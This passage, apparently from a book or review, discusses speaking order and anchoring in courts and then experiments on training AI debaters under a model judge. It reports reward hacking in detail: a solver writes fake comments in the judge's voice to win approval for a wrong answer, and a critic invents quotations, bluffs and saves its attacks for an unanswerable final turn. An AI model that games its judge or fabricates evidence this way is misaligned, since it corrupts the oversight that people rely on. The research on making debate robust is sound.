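Courts also have to decide who speaks last. In most Western legal systems, the defence recommends a sentence after the prosecution demands one, to balance the two sides' influence on the judge. In *The Last Word in Court*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2005) tested whether this order protects the defendant.

*Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes an experiment in which researchers gave German legal professionals the file of an invented rape case and asked them to recommend a sentence on behalf of the defence. The two versions of the file differed only in whether the prosecutor demanded 12 or 34 months in prison. Participants asked for a longer sentence when the prosecutor had demanded 34 months. None of them said they had tried to adapt to the prosecutor's demand. They described strategies such as rebutting the prosecution or asking for the lowest possible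 sentence.

The researchers then showed each request, together with the prosecutor's preceding demand, to another group of judges and prosecutors, who decided the sentence. The higher demand led to longer sentences. A statistical analysis attributed most of this effect to the defence's request, which had moved towards the prosecutor's number. This analysis relies partly on correlations, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Experienced criminal lawyers were as susceptible as others, but more confident in their decisions.

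A hypothetical example shows why speaking last may not help the defence. Suppose the judge's sentence is a weighted average of the two requests. A firm defence asks for 6 months whatever the prosecutor demands. A defence influenced by the prosecutor asks for 6 months after a demand for 12 but 17 after a demand for 34, and its higher request raises the sentence.

| Weight on the last request | Defence | Sentence after a demand for 12 months | Sentence after a demand for 34 months |
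|---|---|---|---|
| One half | Firm | 9 months | 20 months |
| One half | Drifts | 9 months | 25.5 months |
| Two thirds | Firm | 8 months | 15.3 months |
| Two thirds | Drifts | 8 months | 22.7 months |

Giving the last speaker more weight protects the client when the defense lawyer speaks last and holds firm. If the lawyer drifts, the judge gives that extra weight to a request the prosecutor has already pushed up, and the client is worse off than with a firm lawyer and no extra weight for the last speaker.

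A first number may also influence the judge directly. Englich describes an experiment on a shoplifting case in which junior lawyers rolled dice to set the sentence the prosecutor demanded. The dice were loaded to give either three or nine months, and the lawyers chose longer sentences after rolling a nine. In a related test, they recognised incriminating words faster after a high demand than after a low one. Considering a harsh sentence seems to bring the reasons for it to mind, so even an arbitrary number can change which evidence a judge thinks about.

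In other experiments Englich reports, judges gave shorter sentences when the defence spoke first, even though neither side's request changed. Strengthening the defence's arguments had no detectable effect on the sentence, although participants could tell the strong arguments from the weak ones. If that result is reliable, it is worrying for debate, because a judge may recognise the better argument and still not act on it.

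The evidence that the first request matters more is disputed. In *Combined Anchoring*, Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021) gave 475 German law students a detailed manslaughter case with requests from both sides, varying the size of the requests and which side went first. Both requests influenced the sentence, but the order made no difference. The pattern of answers suggested that some students followed one side's number and some the other's.

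Imhoff and Nickolaus also point out that many earlier experiments asked participants whether the prosecutor's demand was too high or too low before they chose a sentence. Judges in real trials aren't asked this, and the anchoring effect can disappear without the question. Giving some weight to a trained prosecutor's recommendation may also be reasonable. Their own participants could look back at either request before deciding, much as a judge can consult notes. Someone who hears a debate once and can't review it might be more sensitive to speaking order.

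These results don't contradict the main finding of Englich and colleagues. Imhoff and Nickolaus wrote both requests themselves, so the prosecutor's request could not influence the defence's. A prosecutor could therefore benefit from speaking first even if the judge treats both positions equally, because the first request changes what the second speaker asks for.

Stetson University's *ORDER AS A FORM OF PERSUASION* (2022), a commentary for trial lawyers, quotes a study that asked people partway through a trial which way they were leaning. The researchers had predicted that this would make the first side more influential, but they found no support for that prediction. Asking human debate judges for their opinion every round may therefore do less harm than the discussions among model judges suggested.

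If an AI debate were about a quantity, such as the probability that a plan will fail, and the debaters were free to choose their answers, Bob's answer could drift toward Alice's. If Alice opened with 80%, Bob might say 50% when he would otherwise have said 20%. Having both debaters commit to a number before either sees the other's would prevent this. Bob can't drift this way in a debate between two fixed answers, such as "dog" and "cat", because he can't choose an answer between them.

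## Training debaters to win against a fixed judge

Prompted debaters can reveal a judge's weaknesses, but only training shows whether debaters will learn to exploit them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained debaters at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems with known answers in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model's verdicts are the reward used to train another.

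### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

The problems were similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. A solver, Alice, wrote a solution ending in a final answer. In the debate formats, a critic, Bob, then attacked it. A single model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played both roles under different prompts, and each role kept its reasoning private. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the held-out problems. The debating model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

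| Format | What the judge reads | Alice's reward | Bob's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | Alice's solution | Share of votes for her | – |
| Critique | Solution, Bob's critique | Share of votes for her | Share of votes against her |
| Critique and rebuttal | Solution, critique, Alice's reply | Share of votes for her | Share of votes against her |
| True answers | No judge | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | – |

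The judge had to decide only whether Alice's final answer was right. It voted eight times on each solution, so if six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. Critiques and rebuttals were limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, and a debater who exceeded the limit lost some reward. The last format shows roughly how well the model could do with a perfect judge. In the others, the researchers used the true answers only to measure results.

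They measured the judge's quality with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares its verdicts with the truth. With "accepted" and "rejected" meaning the judge's verdict on Alice's answer, the formula is

(right accepted × wrong rejected − wrong accepted × right rejected) / √(all accepted × all rejected × all right × all wrong)

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The next table uses invented judges that each read 70 correct solutions and 30 wrong ones.

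| Judge | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Accuracy | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 | 20 | 80% | 0.52 |
| Believes almost every solution | 70 | 3 | 73% | 0.27 |
| Believes almost every critique | 7 | 30 | 37% | 0.18 |

The fault in the middle row barely changes accuracy, because most solutions are right anyway, but it cuts the coefficient by about half. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling coefficient as the sign of reward hacking, which here means debaters exploiting the judge's errors to raise their reward.

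### What the solver learned without an opponent

When Alice had no critic, her reward kept rising after her accuracy had begun to fall. She learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of Bob, who was absent. About 90% of her solutions did this by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. She also learned to sound authoritative, take shortcuts and declare problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

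In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types the top one whenever there is time. Letter 8 was typed before lunch, and the problem is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. Alice assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch, which gives 128 orders. But the secretary might already have typed letter 9, or it might arrive later in the afternoon, and including these cases gives the correct answer, 704. Alice repeatedly wrote in her solution that the judge would agree and included an imaginary Bob who "can't find flaws", and the judge accepted her answer of 128.

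These comments are pressure, since they give the judge no evidence about the letters. They also work on any problem. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than learning to solve problems did. They suggest that the judge's weaknesses may be the same from one problem to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific.

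### What changed when a critic joined

With a critic, the judge's quality stayed stable for much longer, and Alice didn't develop the habit of impersonating the judge. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the true answers set the reward. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training with an exploitable judge and training with a perfect one.

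The two-point gain is less certain than the published probability of 99.9%, because that calculation treats several solutions to the same problem as independent evidence. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the probability too high. They also had only three runs without a critic, four with a critic, and one with true answers.

After the peak, Alice's accuracy declined without a critic but held steady for many more steps with one. This difference matters more than the peak itself. The researchers could find each peak because they knew the answers, but a developer using debate on questions without known answers couldn't tell when to stop training. They would need a method that stays near its peak without supervision.

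Slower learning alone could have delayed judge exploitation in this comparison. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable with two roles, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. A solution-only run at the reduced rate would show how much of the benefit came from Bob. There is some evidence that Alice had finished learning rather than just slowed down. When the researchers matched versions of Alice and Bob from different stages of training, later versions of Alice no longer did consistently better against the same Bob after about 40% of the run.

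### When the longest critique wins

In early trials without word limits, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he soon won almost every debate. The judge favoured length, as model judges also do when the debaters are untrained. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

A judge that always sides with Bob also gives Alice almost no reward, whether her solution is right or wrong, so she no longer has an incentive to prefer a right one.

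The judge gave its only verdict after reading both Alice's solution and Bob's critique, so Bob's success looks like capitulation but doesn't establish it. The judge might have accepted the solution at first and then switched in response to a long critique, or it might have preferred the longer of the two texts. Asking for a verdict on the solution alone would distinguish these explanations, though the remedy in both cases would be to limit the critique.

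The limits worked at all three lengths, with similar accuracy. Bob learned to point out steps that Alice really had skipped, which the judge found convincing. He also learned to quibble over the wording of a problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles won him a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority. In one debate, Alice correctly found that x had to be 64 or 1/4, and showed separately that x = 1 didn't work. Bob called her treatment of x = 1 contradictory. The judge redid the calculation and rejected his objection.

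With a 150-word limit, Bob became more aggressive, used bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game. A shorter limit may restrain him because, as in the worked model, a debater with little room keeps whatever moves the judge most. A specific error seems to have persuaded this judge more per word than emphasis did. With a judge more easily moved by emphasis, a short limit would instead lead Bob to cut the evidence first.

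Word limits also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error when the explanation needs more than 150 words. Kenton and colleagues consider finding a less restrictive way to balance the game an important problem for future work.

### A judge that believes invented quotations

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Bob began making up quotations from Alice's solution, falsely claiming that she had misread the problem, and adding bold text and capitals. The judge was easily swayed. Bob's valid critiques mostly caught Alice's copying mistakes.

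The judge had Alice's whole solution, so it could have exposed a false quotation by searching for the words. It didn't check, and neither did the model judge that treated a critic's disagreement as testimony in the programming debates. The quotation tool that Khan and colleagues gave their debaters should stop this particular bluff.

Giving Alice a rebuttal helped considerably. The judge's quality held up best with a critique and rebuttal, less well with only a critique, and worst with neither. Accuracy followed the same order. With the weakened judge and a rebuttal, Alice was nearly as accurate as she had been with the stronger judge and only a critique. The weakened judge's quality started lower than the stronger judge's but declined at about the same rate. Its short replies also discussed the mathematical details again.

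The debaters' conduct did not improve. Bob kept bluffing, and Alice's rebuttals began to include bold text, capitals and accusations against him. Kenton and colleagues see the better judging as tentative support for longer debates, but admit these tactics were not what they had hoped for.

A rebuttal lets Alice say that she never wrote the words Bob attributes to her, but it also means she speaks last instead of Bob. If the judge favours whoever speaks last, some of the improvement may come from that bias now favouring Alice, who is usually right. The coefficient can't rule this out, because a judge that believes almost every critique scores badly, and anything that made it more willing to accept solutions would raise its score. One could test this by comparing a real rebuttal with a final turn in which Alice only repeats her answer.

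Training may also have contributed, because the researchers trained one randomly chosen turn in each example. Adding a third turn therefore reduced training on Alice's original solution from about half of the examples to a third. With the stronger judge, the rebuttal gave no advantage, apparently because the judge already did well without it.

### Why a lying critic can still teach the solver

Alice became more accurate while Bob learned to invent quotations because only Alice can choose which answer to defend. She can improve her chances of winning by finding the right one. Bob earns more only when the judge rejects Alice's answer, so in practice he has to argue against it. If she is right, he must either concede and lose or mislead the judge.

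Training led him to behave the same way under two different prompts. The usual one called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded. The other prompt told him to give the strongest evidence against Alice.

The table below uses invented figures for a solver who is right 70% of the time. It shows how a change in Bob can be bad for the judge and still leave Alice with a reason to be right.

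| Critic | Right solution wins | Wrong solution wins | Bob wins | Judge's accuracy | Alice's gain from being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90% | 30% | 28% | 84% | 60 points |
| Bluffs often | 40% | 10% | 69% | 55% | 30 points |
| Wins every debate | 0% | 0% | 100% | 30% | 0 points |

Bob more than doubles his wins by bluffing, and the judge becomes little more accurate than chance. Yet a right solution is now four times as likely to win as a wrong one. Alice still does better by being right, but she gains less from it, which would slow her learning. She stops learning only when Bob's bluffs make right and wrong solutions equally likely to lose, which nearly happened when his critiques were unlimited.

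This also explains why a better solver can make a critic less honest. If the judge rules correctly, Bob can win honestly only when Alice is wrong. He can win half the debates if she is right 50% of the time, but only one in twenty if she is right 95% of the time. Almost all the extra reward available to him then comes from attacking right answers.

Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment in which this split was sharper. The researchers who ran it trained a smaller open model, Qwen3-30B, on easier competition problems. They restricted the length of its reasoning, perhaps because it could already mostly solve the problems. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to condemn solutions harshly without good reason, and a weak judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In the format that gave the critic two turns, including the last, it learned to call a solution correct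 at first and then attack it in its final statement, when the solver could no longer reply. The figures come from a single run of each format, so they are more useful as an illustration of the behaviour than as a measure of how often it happens.

The critic in that format saved its attack for the last turn, and Alice's tactics at DeepMind became cruder in the rebuttal, where she had the last word. So debaters in both roles learned to apply pressure when nobody could reply. If both gave their final statements simultaneously, neither could wait for a turn the other couldn't answer, but both could still use those statements for emphasis.

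Kenton and colleagues tested the split more directly by instructing the debaters to mislead. They told Alice to hide a subtle mistake in her solution and give a wrong answer. At first she did, sometimes openly, writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." Training then taught her to ignore the instruction, and her peak accuracy was similar to that of solvers with the normal prompt. When the researchers told both debaters to mislead the weakened judge, Alice again learned to solve the problems properly, but Bob kept inventing errors in her arithmetic that the judge believed.

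An instruction is much easier to override than a goal acquired in training, so this is an easy test of whether debate could correct a dishonest system. It does show that the same reward affects the two roles differently, because Alice had to abandon the instruction in order to win, while Bob could benefit from following it.

The critic's dishonesty could still matter if developers discard the critic after training and use only the solver's answers, because Alice and Bob were the same model under different prompts. A model that learns to answer truthfully in one role also learns to deceive a judge in the other, and the experiment didn't measure whether the deception spreads beyond debate. Using separate models would reduce this risk, but it would double the memory needed for weights and would not make the critic honest.

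Earlier training experiments couldn't reveal this division because they assigned each debater a side. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen and colleagues (2024) used questions about long stories with two possible answers, and each debater had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Training the debaters made the judge more accurate, but a debater that is assigned an answer can't learn to choose the right one. Their experiment therefore tests whether training produces more useful arguments, while the DeepMind experiment also tests whether it produces better answers.

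### A critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth

If the problem is that Bob always gains when the judge rejects Alice's solution, one could reward him for a correct verdict instead. Kenton and colleagues tried this using the true answers and a frozen solver. Bob now had to support Alice when she was right and refute her when she was wrong. In a comparison run, he only had to say whether her solution was correct, with no judge to persuade.

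Bob learned to classify solutions reasonably well but improved only slowly at convincing the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too resistant to changing its initial assessment, or too noisy to give Bob a clear signal. The first would be a worrying kind of entrenchment, because an honest critic would struggle to correct the judge even after identifying the right verdict.

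The published results can't show whether the judge is entrenched or noisy, because they include only Bob's average reward, which would rise slowly in either case. Suppose Alice is wrong and the judge is entrenched, so 95% of its votes accept her solution whatever Bob writes. His good critiques then earn no more reward than his bad ones. Now suppose the judge is noisy, and a good critique reduces its acceptance rate from 50% to 45%. With eight votes, chance alone typically moves the result by about 18 percentage points, so a five-point improvement is almost impossible to detect in any one debate.

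More votes would help Bob learn from the noisy judge but not from the entrenched one. A researcher could tell the two apart by asking the judge to vote many times on the solution alone, then many more times after seeing the critique. If the votes were evenly split both times, the judge is probably noisy. If the votes strongly favored one side at first and still did after a clear refutation, that would suggest the judge is entrenched.

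Even that test would need a measure of how good the critiques were. Bob may know that an answer is wrong without being able to find the mistake, and a sound judge should not give in to a bare assertion. The rules also made his task harder, because the judge had to rule on the final answer, and a real gap in Alice's reasoning doesn't prove her answer wrong. A judge that agreed with Bob about the gap might still have to solve the problem itself.

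The trials without word limits also make it less clear that this judge was stubborn. Long critiques moved it to Bob's side in almost every debate, so its verdicts were not generally fixed. It may still have resisted short, honest arguments while giving in to long critiques, much as Gemma resisted changing an answer it could see but overreacted to disagreement. But Bob's task was easier in those trials because he only had to argue for rejection.

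### Does the critic need training at all?

Bob becomes dishonest because he is rewarded for winning. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, a critic that is prompted but never trained, and did no better than with the solver alone. They conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. They also tried showing the judge two of Alice's solutions side by side and rewarding the one it preferred. This format made untrained judges less likely to abandon right answers, but Alice exploited the judge faster than when it saw one solution at a time. Both solutions came from a model learning the same tricks, and neither contained a criticism of the other.

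Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reached a different conclusion about the critic in 2026 using a substitute for training that takes less compute. Its researchers generated 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. To imitate the effect of training, they chose the solutions and rebuttals that did best with the judge and the critiques that hurt a solution most. This method, called best-of-N selection, lets researchers strengthen one debater while leaving the other unchanged.

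The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 without private reasoning, and the main judge was a smaller open model that answered only "yes" or "no". The 28 questions came from sets of programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and formal proofs in the language Lean.

| Change to the debate | Programming | Puzzles | Formal proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a prompted critic | Reduced judge exploitation | Improved accuracy | Reduced judge exploitation |
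| Selecting the strongest critique | No significant gain | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| Adding a rebuttal | Improved accuracy | Improved accuracy | Reduced accuracy |

Without a critic, selecting the programs the judge liked best lowered their accuracy. Adding a prompted critic reversed this, but selecting its most damaging critiques did not detectably improve accuracy further. In a follow-up comment, a reader who reanalysed the data reported that extra critiques helped mostly when averaged, which makes the judge's score less noisy, and that picking the harshest critique made little difference except in programming debates with a rebuttal.

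The extra rebuttal turn does not always help. On formal proofs, it made the solver more likely to win but less likely to be right. Giving the solver more room to think worked better than debate on these proofs, while debate worked better than the same amount of extra thinking on the other two sets.

In one programming example, the judge reached the right verdict for a bad reason. The program had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a network. For a walk starting at a centre with two neighbours, it gave 6. In a weak critique, the critic also got 6 but dismissed the match as an accident, and the judge had a 59% chance of accepting the program. In a strong critique, the critic said the answer was 4, and that chance fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, but 4 is wrong too. The first step always reaches one neighbour,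 and getting from there to the other takes four more on average, so the answer is 5. The program was wrong, as the critic claimed, but the judge accepted a false calculation as proof. Training on that verdict would reward the critic's confidence as much as its choice of a useful case to check.

The disagreement with DeepMind over trained critics may be smaller than it looks. Selection can only choose among arguments the model already produces, while training can make a rare trick common. A solver trained for longer might learn to get past a fixed critic, and a trained critic would then be more useful. The Arcadia researchers say that their questions may have been too easy, or their selection too weak, to show the benefit, and that their method can't detect small improvements. Neither experiment shows how long a prompted critic would remain useful once the solver had adapted to it.

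### Training without a judge to persuade

Another possible remedy is to change the critic's role. In prover-estimator debate, Bob gives probabilities for Alice's claims instead of attacking them, so he doesn't need to argue that a correct claim is wrong. In the symposium paper *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models to play this game on long reading passages.

The debaters began as Llama models with one billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. More capable models labelled the smaller claims in each debate true or false. Bob trained directly on these labels after every round of debates, while Alice's training rewarded her for finding his mistakes and reaching correct answers. She updated only once every five rounds so that Bob could adapt to her strategy first, as one version of the theory assumes.

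Neither Alice nor Bob clearly improved. Bob's accuracy fluctuated around 60% without a lasting upward trend, and Alice's reward was mostly negative. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate, Alice's smaller claims had little to do with the original claim, and nearly all of Bob's estimates were close to 50%.

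The abstract says that the agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative behaviour. The results support only the second description, and even that may overstate how much the agents learned. Guan and Hou measured how far Alice had moved from the untrained model and found almost no change. She received at most 20 updates in 100 rounds. Because she changed so little, her behaviour can't show which strategies the game rewards.

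The experiment also has little bearing on capitulation or entrenchment, because the rewards came from labels instead of a fixed judge's response to arguments. It does show that theoretical incentives have no effect if the models are too weak to act on them. Guan and Hou propose training the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable, and restricting the prover to a few clear types of claim, before training the two together.
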